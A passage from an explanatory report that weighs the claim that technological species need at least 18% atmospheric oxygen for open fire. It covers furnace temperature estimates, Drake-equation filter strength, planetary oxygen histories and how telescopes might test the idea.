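Lava is the best of the three. Submarine vents are too cool, but lava could melt bronze and turn iron ore into iron, if someone put the ore in a pot with charcoal. It could also make the charcoal, which forms when wood gets hot without much air. In *Big Think*, Frank doubts that volcanic vents would be common enough for industries to develop around them. He seems right that this is unlikely, because lava flows are rare and dangerous, and they cool. There are even fewer options under water. Lingam and colleagues suggest that strong oxidants might react with other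 chemicals there and provide heat as fire does, but they know of no example.

Balbi and Frank show that burning biomass is by far the easiest way to get the heat, but not that it is the only way. This supports a weaker version of premise 3, that a species without open fires is far less likely to smelt metal.

### Furnaces in thin oxygen

Smiths burn charcoal, which is dry and smokeless, inside walls that hold in the heat, and they blow air onto it. A furnace might therefore work in air where an open fire would go out.

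Balbi and Frank do not calculate how hot it would get, but a rough estimate (this report's own) is simple to make. Suppose that carbon burns completely in oxygen mixed with nitrogen and that no heat escapes. Each mole of carbon releases 393,500 joules, which heats one mole of carbon dioxide and $n$ moles of nitrogen, where $n$ is the number of nitrogen molecules for each oxygen molecule. The temperature rise is then

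$$\Delta T = \frac{393{,}500}{54 + 33n}$$

Here 54 and 33 are the approximate heat capacities of carbon dioxide and nitrogen, in joules per mole per kelvin.

That describes the hottest part of the furnace, near the air inlet. Further in, the carbon dioxide reacts with more charcoal to form the carbon monoxide that smelting requires, and this reaction absorbs heat. If all the carbon dioxide turned into carbon monoxide, the temperature rise would be only $221{,}000/(66 + 33n)$.

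| Oxygen | Nitrogen per oxygen, $n$ | Rise if carbon burns to CO₂ | Rise if carbon burns to CO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3.8 | 2,200 K | 1,160 K |
| 18% | 4.6 | 1,930 K | 1,020 K |
| 15% | 5.7 | 1,630 K | 870 K |
| 10% | 9.0 | 1,120 K | 610 K |

The hottest part of an ideal furnace would still be hot enough to melt iron at 15% oxygen, but at 10% it would barely melt copper, with no margin for heat loss.

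Real furnaces lose a lot of heat. If they lose the same share at every oxygen level, a furnace that reaches 1,200°C in our air would reach about 1,050°C at 18% oxygen and about 890°C at 15%. At 18% it would be just too cool to cast pure copper, though a smith could make up the difference with thicker walls or a stronger blast. At 15% the smith would need a considerably better furnace. Neither case looks hopeless, and the temperature doesn't drop suddenly at 18%.

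Exhaled air contains only about 16 to 17% oxygen, so furnaces blown by human breath give a rough check on whether a furnace can work with less oxygen. Meanwell and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that breath can bring a charcoal furnace to 1,200°C, although even a small furnace would need several people blowing at once. They also tested replicas of the ceramic blowpipe tips from Mayapán. Three tips fed a charcoal-filled crucible 15 centimetres wide with as much air as one person can blow, and it stayed above copper's melting point. But this second test used ordinary air, and a jet of breath draws in the ordinary air around it, so neither result shows that a furnace would work on a planet where all the air was at 16% oxygen.

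Modern engineers can burn fuel at much lower oxygen levels by heating the air first. *Numerical simulation of Delft-jet-in-hot-coflow (DJHC) flames using the Eddy Dissipation Concept model* (2021) explains that fuel will burn in heavily diluted air if the gases enter the burner hot enough to ignite by themselves. *Numerical investigation of MILD combustion using Multi-Environment Eulerian Probability Density Function modeling* (2021) simulates such flames in hot gas with 10.9% and 7.6% oxygen and compares the results with measurements. But this technique helps only a species that already has a source of heat.

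At oxygen levels just below the threshold, the main obstacle is lighting a fire and keeping it burning. A good furnace can reach the required temperature once its charcoal is burning.

### Learning from natural fires

Frank replies that many of these alternatives come too late in a species' development. "We're really focused here on young species," he told Cooper and Ferrell. Creatures that had never seen fire would have no reason to invent bellows. Early humans saw lightning set trees and grass alight, and learned to use the flames before they could make their own. In *Big Think*, Frank imagines clever creatures in air with 1% oxygen who never see a tree burn, and so never get the idea of using fire to cook food, clear land or melt metal.

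This is the strongest part of the case for premise 3, and human history supports it. According to Balbi and Frank's paper, people may have controlled fire 1.5 million years ago, but they made copper tools and weapons only from the sixth millennium BC. Metalworkers could therefore draw on a great deal of earlier experience with hearths.

The example of 1% oxygen makes the question look easier than it is, though, because an animal large enough to build a furnace probably couldn't live there. At 16 or 17%, such an animal probably could live, and very dry vegetation might occasionally burn. At 13%, lava would still char wood, and someone might notice that the embers glow brighter in the wind. A species would have far fewer chances to learn about fire than we had, but it might have millions of years to learn.

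The neurologist Steven Novella presses this point in a blog post, *Oxygen As A Technosignature* (2024). He argues that evolution has found many solutions no designer would have thought of, and that with trillions of worlds available, even a very improbable route to technology may succeed somewhere unless it is physically impossible. Novella nonetheless thinks the bottleneck may be useful as a statistical claim, since open fire offers an easy and likely route. This seems right, because if technology were a thousand times less likely without fire, the bottleneck would be severe even though a few fireless civilizations might exist.

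Frank made a similar concession when asked about life in low oxygen. He suggested to Cooper and Ferrell that communities of bacteria might extract metals from the ground and build things with them, perhaps even "natural radio telescopes". The extraction is plausible, since mining companies already use bacteria to dissolve copper out of low-grade ore, but nobody has proposed how microbes would build a telescope with the metal.

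### Fire and the evolution of intelligence

The last two premises concern the gap between the oxygen that fire needs and the oxygen that brains need. Mills and colleagues put the minimum for fire at 87.8% of today's oxygen level. They note that Earth's air probably reached this level at around the same time as the lower level that humans need, by the end of the Paleozoic Oxygenation Event. Earth's history therefore has no clear example of a long period when animals like us could have breathed but not lit a fire.

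Balbi and Frank's own account of fire may also make premise 5 less secure. They list cooking among the benefits of fire, because it makes more of the energy in food available and arguably allowed our ancestors to evolve larger brains. Lingam and colleagues add that fire removed poisons from food, kept predators away and gave people a place to gather. If fire helped to make humans intelligent, then a planet without fire may lack intelligent species as well as furnaces. The need for oxygen would still make civilizations rarer, but partly by preventing intelligence from evolving.

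How much this matters depends on whether other animals could become intelligent without cooking. Octopuses, dolphins and crows are clever but eat no cooked food, so an animal can be quite intelligent without it. Nobody knows whether cooking is necessary for the kind of intelligence needed to build furnaces.

### Machines and manufactured oxygen

Balbi and Frank extend their claim to artificial or "post-biological" life, such as intelligent machines that have outlived their makers. Such beings would not breathe, but in Balbi and Frank's view, they would still need enough atmospheric oxygen for large-scale industry.

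This does not follow from the rest of the argument, which is about how a species gets started. An established industry can melt metal with electricity, as many steelworks do today, and can generate it from sunlight or nuclear power. It can also get oxygen for furnaces by concentrating the little that is in the air or by splitting water.

A furnace needs only the oxygen that passes through it, so a species making oxygen for its furnaces would not have to supply the whole planet. *Terraforming Mars* (2026) estimates that an oxygen atmosphere for all of Mars would require $8.2 \times 10^{17}$ kilograms of the gas and at least $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ joules to produce it. That minimum is about 20,000 times the energy that humanity used in 2021, which *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* (2024) puts at 595 exajoules.

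The Mars figures do support a narrower version of the claim. They imply that making a kilogram of oxygen takes nearly 15 megajoules, while burning charcoal in it releases only about 12. An industry on a planet without free oxygen therefore could not power itself by making oxygen and burning fuel in it. It would need another source of energy, but our own industry already has several.

Frank's later remarks also fit poorly with Balbi and Frank's paper. Cooper and Ferrell write that our technology would not suddenly stop working if Earth's oxygen fell below 18%, and Frank told them that a technological species can "free itself from the constraints of stellar and planetary evolution". The deuterium paper likewise expects that robotic descendants could tolerate a wider range of environments than their builders. It proposes looking for planets where a long-lived civilization has removed much of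 the deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, from the water to fuel nuclear fusion. That sign of technology would not depend on atmospheric oxygen. The original builders would probably still have needed fire, but their machines could work on planets where no fire had ever burned.

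## 2024 to 2026: how strong a filter the threshold would be

Even if young species need fire and fire needs 18% oxygen, the bottleneck could be too weak to explain an empty Galaxy. It rules out only planets with enough oxygen for intelligence but too little for fire, so its strength depends on how common those planets are. Balbi and Frank don't estimate how common they are, but they write that the bottleneck would be a "partial solution" to the Fermi paradox if theory showed that planets seldom reach high oxygen.

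### How many planets the threshold removes

The bottleneck acts on $f_c$, the technology factor in the Drake equation. Let $q$ be the fraction of planets with intelligent life that have at least 18% oxygen, and let $r$ be the chance of technology on a planet without open fires, relative to the chance on a planet with them. The oxygen requirement then multiplies $f_c$ by

$$q + (1-q)\,r$$

If technology is impossible without fire, $r$ is zero and the factor is $q$. If technology is a thousand times less likely without fire, the factor can't fall below one in a thousand, no matter how rare oxygen is.

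Nobody knows $q$, but some made-up distributions of oxygen levels show how it varies. The maximum is set at 35% oxygen, since Balbi and Frank think vegetation could not survive much more. The minimum for intelligence is set at either 12%, the figure for small mammals, or 2%, the figure for a simple circulation. Within each range, oxygen is assumed to be spread either evenly, so that every percentage point is equally likely, or evenly in logarithm, so that every doubling is equally likely.

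| Assumed spread of oxygen | Pass if fire needs 16% | Pass if fire needs 18% | Pass if fire needs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 12% to 35% | 83% | 74% | 65% |
| Even in logarithm, 12% to 35% | 73% | 62% | 52% |
| Even, 2% to 35% | 58% | 52% | 45% |
| Even in logarithm, 2% to 35% | 27% | 23% | 20% |

The 74%, for example, is $(35-18)/(35-12)$, and the 23% is $\ln(35/18)/\ln(35/2)$. The exact oxygen threshold for fire affects the result much less than the distribution of oxygen levels across planets and the minimum oxygen level for intelligence. In all of these cases, the fire threshold makes civilizations less than ten times rarer.

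In 2016 Frank and the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan asked how improbable technology must be for humans to be the only technological species in the history of the observable universe. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) revisits their answer, a probability of about $2.5 \times 10^{-24}$ for each planet in a habitable zone. With roughly $4 \times 10^{21}$ such planets, the expected number of technological species is 0.01, so if history ran a hundred times, a technological species would appear in about one run.

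For humans to be alone by this standard, the chances of life, intelligence and technology must together amount to a reduction of nearly 24 factors of ten. A pass rate of 23% accounts for 0.6 of a factor of ten, and a pass rate of 74% accounts for 0.1. The Fermi paradox mostly concerns our own Galaxy, where the total reduction needed is smaller. Scaling by Baak and Snoek's star counts gives a limit on the combined chance of about $1.7 \times 10^{-13}$, or about 13 factors of ten. A smaller reduction would be enough if civilizations die out quickly, since few would then exist at the same time as ours.

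A bottleneck of this strength would do little to reassure anyone worried about the Great Filter. We have already passed it, but other steps, perhaps in our future, would still have to account for almost all of the improbability.

The bottleneck could be much stronger. For $q$ to be one in a thousand, nearly every planet with intelligent life would have to stay below 18% oxygen. That could happen if oxygen stalled at 1 or 2% on most living planets, as it did on Earth for over a billion years, and intelligence could still evolve there. If intelligence could not evolve there, low oxygen might still leave the Galaxy without technological species, but mainly by reducing $f_i$ rather than by preventing fire.

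### Whether high oxygen is a matter of time

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to match the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a star lasts, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it and the few that do produce it late.

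Such planets have to get through one or more hard steps, each of which would take, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable. The probability of completing $n$ hard steps by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. On a planet that completes them all, the last one comes on average $n/(n+1)$ of the way through the habitable period. Recent models suggest Earth will stay habitable until it is about 5.6 billion years old. Humans arrived when it was 4.6 billion years old, 82% of the way through, which fits four or five hard steps. A popular list has five: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans.

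Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. Biologists often judge a step improbable because it seems to have happened only once, but other lineages may have taken it and died out, or the first to succeed may have left no room for others. Complex cells, for instance, gained photosynthesis by taking in cyanobacteria more than a billion years ago. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* did the same with different cyanobacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago, though many biologists had thought this happened only once. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these had lived and died out in the Precambrian, we would probably never have known.

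Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to slow changes at Earth's surface, above all in oxygen. Humans could not have lived here permanently during the first 91% of Earth's history, however quickly evolution worked. Some researchers think that oxygen overwhelmed the gases that consumed it within about 100,000 years of the first oxygen-releasing photosynthesis. Others think this took hundreds of millions of years, perhaps because Earth's interior had to cool first. In both accounts, the Great Oxidation Event needed only time. In some models, the rise to modern oxygen levels was also "only a matter of time" once oxygen-releasing photosynthesis had evolved.

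If that is true of most living planets, the fire threshold delays technology more than it prevents it. The speed of the oxygen rise also matters, because if other planets pass from the human minimum to the fire threshold as quickly as Earth seems to have done, few will be between the two levels at any given time.

The two papers, both co-written by Frank, are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Balbi and Frank call oxygen a "strong bottleneck" and argue that technology requires 18% oxygen. Mills and colleagues repeat that requirement but argue that planets may tend to reach it, and they expect signs of technology to be common on old Earth-like planets if neither biology nor geology poses a hard step. If both papers are right, the bottleneck is weak. Anyone who uses it to explain why we haven't detected alien technology therefore has to reject the optimistic view of oxygen that Frank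 helped to put forward.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they allow that the oxygen rise might itself be improbable. A planet with a different mass, composition or orbit might never produce oxygen faster than it loses it. The published version of their paper also notes that oxygen might rise too late, shortly before the biosphere dies. Earth took about 4.2 billion years to reach the fire threshold. If its oxygen had taken a third longer to rise, fire would have become possible just as the planet stopped being habitable, so a delay of that size would also act as a filter.

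Wildfires may also help to keep oxygen at a level where fire is possible. Watson and colleagues argued that forests can't grow back after fires at 25% oxygen. If so, photosynthesis would fall at that level, and oxygen would fall with it. Balbi and Frank describe this feedback but add that others dispute the 25% figure, because moist plants might persist above 30%.

The exact ceiling matters little for the bottleneck. A feedback that works through fire can only hold oxygen at a level where things burn, so any planet whose oxygen it controls has passed the threshold or is close to it. But fire can't lift a planet out of low oxygen. If other processes hold oxygen at 10%, no fires start and the feedback never begins. The feedback also needs land plants, which an ocean world would lack.

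### Planets that may never reach 18%

Several recent papers argue that planets like Earth are rare, though they contain less about oxygen than their conclusions might suggest. *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* (Stern and Gerya, 2024) gives the largest reduction in the number of candidate planets. It argues that a civilization needs land, sea and at least 500 million years of plate tectonics, the movement and sinking of rigid plates that renews Earth's crust. Stern and Gerya estimate that at most 0.003% to 0.2% of habitable planets have all of these.

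One of their two factors is the chance that a planet has the right amount of water, which they put between 0.016% and 1.1%. They divide the range of amounts that would leave both land and sea by the range that planets might have, which assumes that every amount is equally likely. For an Earth-sized planet, they put the right amount at 0.007% to 0.027% of the planet's mass, while impacts could deliver anything from 0.008% to 3.8%. An even spread over the second range gives about 0.5% of planets the right amount, but an even spread on a logarithmic scale gives about 20%. Simulations of planets around small stars do support a low figure, of 0.06% to 0.22%.

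The other factor, for plate tectonics, is at most 17%. Stern and Gerya start from an estimate that a third of stars have a composition suited to planets with sinking plates, and halve it because many rocky planets are too small.

Stern and Gerya place both factors in $f_i$, not $f_c$. They think plate tectonics speeds up evolution in five ways, one of which is by raising oxygen levels. Rising mountains shed more sediment, which collects in new basins and buries organic carbon, allowing oxygen to build up. The other four ways involve nutrients, climate, new habitats and steady environmental pressure. Stern and Gerya don't estimate how many planets reach 18% oxygen. Multiplying their result by a separate oxygen factor would rule out some planets twice, because a planet without plate tectonics may lack oxygen for that reason.

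The link to plate tectonics is disputed. Stern and Gerya date the start of modern plate tectonics to between 1 billion and 541 million years ago, but many geologists think it began much earlier. Spohn, Roberge and colleagues (2026), in *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, consider the date less important than the exchange of material between a planet's interior and its surface, which earlier kinds of tectonics probably also provided. *Water Versus Land on Temperate Rocky Planets* finds no evidence that a planet needs plate tectonics to have both land and sea.

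That review argues that all-land and all-ocean planets would have low oxygen because water and nutrients would be scarce. Lack of water limits plant growth over more than half of Earth's land. In the sea, growth is usually limited by phosphorus, which rivers carry from weathered rock. In a simple model, biological productivity on such planets is orders of magnitude below Earth's. But seafloor weathering might also supply phosphorus.

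The most pessimistic headline figures come from *How common are biological ETIs in the Galaxy?* (Scherf and Lammer, 2025), a conference abstract that takes its oxygen limit from Balbi and Frank. According to AlphaGalileo's *Planets Without Plate Tectonics and too Little Carbon Dioxide* (2025), the nearest technological species could be about 33,000 light-years away. Civilizations would have to last at least 280,000 years for even one other to exist at the same time as ours.

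Oxygen seems to account for very little of this. Scherf and Lammer built on the count of suitable planets in *Eta Earth Revisited II* (Scherf, Lammer and Sproß, 2024). *Eta Earth Revisited II* covers star formation, dangerous regions of the Galaxy, the stability of atmospheres, land and oceans, and the possible need for a large moon. It gives a maximum of about 250,000 planets whose air could hold up to 10% carbon dioxide, with an uncertainty range of 10,000 to 7.4 million. It has no factor for the share of planets that reach 18% oxygen.

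The newer work also covers how long biospheres last. Plants need carbon dioxide, which rocks slowly remove from the air. Scherf and Lammer find that a biosphere could last up to 4.2 billion years with 10% carbon dioxide and 3.1 billion with 1%. Both are shorter than the 4.5 billion years technology took to appear on Earth.

Neither the abstract nor the press release gives an estimate of how many planets meet the 18% oxygen requirement. Scherf lists the origin of photosynthesis among the factors that nobody can yet quantify. If only 23% of the planets had enough oxygen, as in the most severe of the made-up distributions above, civilizations would have to last more than four times as long for one to overlap with ours.

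There is more direct reason to doubt that oxygen builds up on planets around M stars, the smallest and most common stars, because these stars are cool and red and emit little of the light that plants use. *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life* (2026) examines TRAPPIST-1e, a roughly Earth-sized planet that orbits very close to its star. The planet receives more than half as much energy as Earth, but mostly as infrared light. Only 0.15% of the star's photons fall in the range that plants use, so the planet gets 0.9% as many usable photons as Earth.

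Nutrients often limit photosynthesis on Earth more than light does, so a hundredfold loss of light need not mean a hundredfold loss of oxygen. Some cyanobacteria also make oxygen with light slightly redder than plants can use. *Possible favored Great Oxidation Event scenario on exoplanets around M-Stars* (2026) proposes that planets around M stars might favour an early rise in oxygen. But Earth's Great Oxidation Event raised oxygen to 2% at most, so a planet could have a similar event early and still have far too little oxygen for fire.

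### Earth as a biased sample

We can't infer from Earth's 21% oxygen how common such levels are on inhabited planets. Any species that learned metalworking from open fires will find that its home planet's air supports fire, whether 90% of planets with intelligent life have such air or only one in a billion.

Carter made the same argument about the origin of life, and Daniel Whitmire has recently challenged it. If a coin has landed heads ten times, we judge whether it is fair by asking how probable ten heads were beforehand, even though we already know the result. Whitmire thinks we should treat life on Earth in the same way. Applied to oxygen, his reasoning would make Earth's air evidence for a high $q$, because enough oxygen for fire is eight times as probable with a $q$ of 80% as with a $q$ of 10%.

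The coin comparison leaves out observer selection, though. It would fit better if people could examine the coin only if it had landed heads. Intelligent creatures on fireless planets have no observatories, so they don't appear in the sample.

Baak and Snoek side with Whitmire but draw a more modest conclusion. If a theory predicts an average of $n$ civilizations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-n}$, which is below 5% when $n$ is below 0.051. They reject theories that predict fewer. When they apply this limit to an earlier set of estimates for the Drake factors, the share predicting less than one civilization in the observable universe drops from 26% to 2.4%. For the Galaxy, it drops only from 48% to 32%. Even if they are right, we learn nothing about oxygen in particular, because the limit applies to the product of all the factors. $q$ could still be tiny if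 life and intelligence are common enough.

Earth's oxygen level might be weak evidence that high oxygen is rare. If high levels were rare, and higher ones rarer still, most fire-using species would live just above the threshold, and Earth's 21% is not far above 18%. But regulation by wildfires would also keep oxygen near that level, and would do so on many planets. We can't tell from one planet which explanation is right.

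### Oxygen in the search for technology

Balbi and Frank suggest that astronomers could look first at planets with enough oxygen for fire and take oxygen into account when judging a possible sign of technology.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand oxygen-rich planets has detectable technology, but only one in a million oxygen-poor planets does. Astronomers then find a signal that technology would be a thousand times more likely to produce than a natural process or an error would. The chance that the signal comes from technology is about 50% if the planet is rich in oxygen and about 0.1% if it is not. The gap between the two starting figures should depend on how firmly one believes in the bottleneck, and on whether long-lived machines might occupy planets where no fire ever burned.

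If astronomers search only oxygen-rich planets, they can't find the fireless civilization that would prove Balbi and Frank wrong. A test of the bottleneck therefore has to include planets with little oxygen, which could easily be inhabited, as Earth was before the Great Oxidation Event.

High oxygen can also mislead. On a planet hot enough for a runaway greenhouse effect, water vapour rises high into the atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it:

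$$\mathrm{2\,H_2O \rightarrow 2\,H_2 + O_2}$$

The light hydrogen escapes to space and the oxygen stays behind. A planet like this could have well over 18% oxygen but no life, and so no wood to burn. Astronomers would need to check the planet's temperature, and preferably look for gases such as methane, which doesn't last long in oxygen unless something keeps supplying it.

No current telescope can detect the light reflected by a rocky planet in the habitable zone of an ordinary star. A planet like ours is about ten billion times fainter than its star, and the best large telescopes on the ground reach a contrast of one to ten million. NASA is studying the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope with a mirror up to 8 metres across, which should reach a contrast of ten billion for nearby Sun-like stars. With enough measurements, changes in a planet's brightness as it turns could yield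 a rough map of its surface. In simulations, these maps show features as small as 2% of the surface, about the size of the Sahara. Such a map would show whether a planet with oxygen also has land where fuel could grow.

Mills and colleagues expect such telescopes to test their model. If there are no hard steps, many older Earth-like planets should have air like ours, while younger ones should resemble Earth at earlier stages. If the rise of oxygen is improbable, air like ours should be rare on planets of any age.

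Determining whether a planet exceeds the fire threshold will be harder than detecting oxygen. A spectrum depends mainly on how many oxygen molecules the light passes through, which rises with oxygen's partial pressure, whereas fire depends mostly on the oxygen fraction. A planet with 7% oxygen at three atmospheres and gravity similar to Earth's would have about as much oxygen above each square metre as Earth does, but a campfire there would very probably go out. To tell the two planets apart, astronomers would also have to measure total pressure, which is difficult because nitrogen, the main gas in Earth's air, leaves very little trace in a spectrum.
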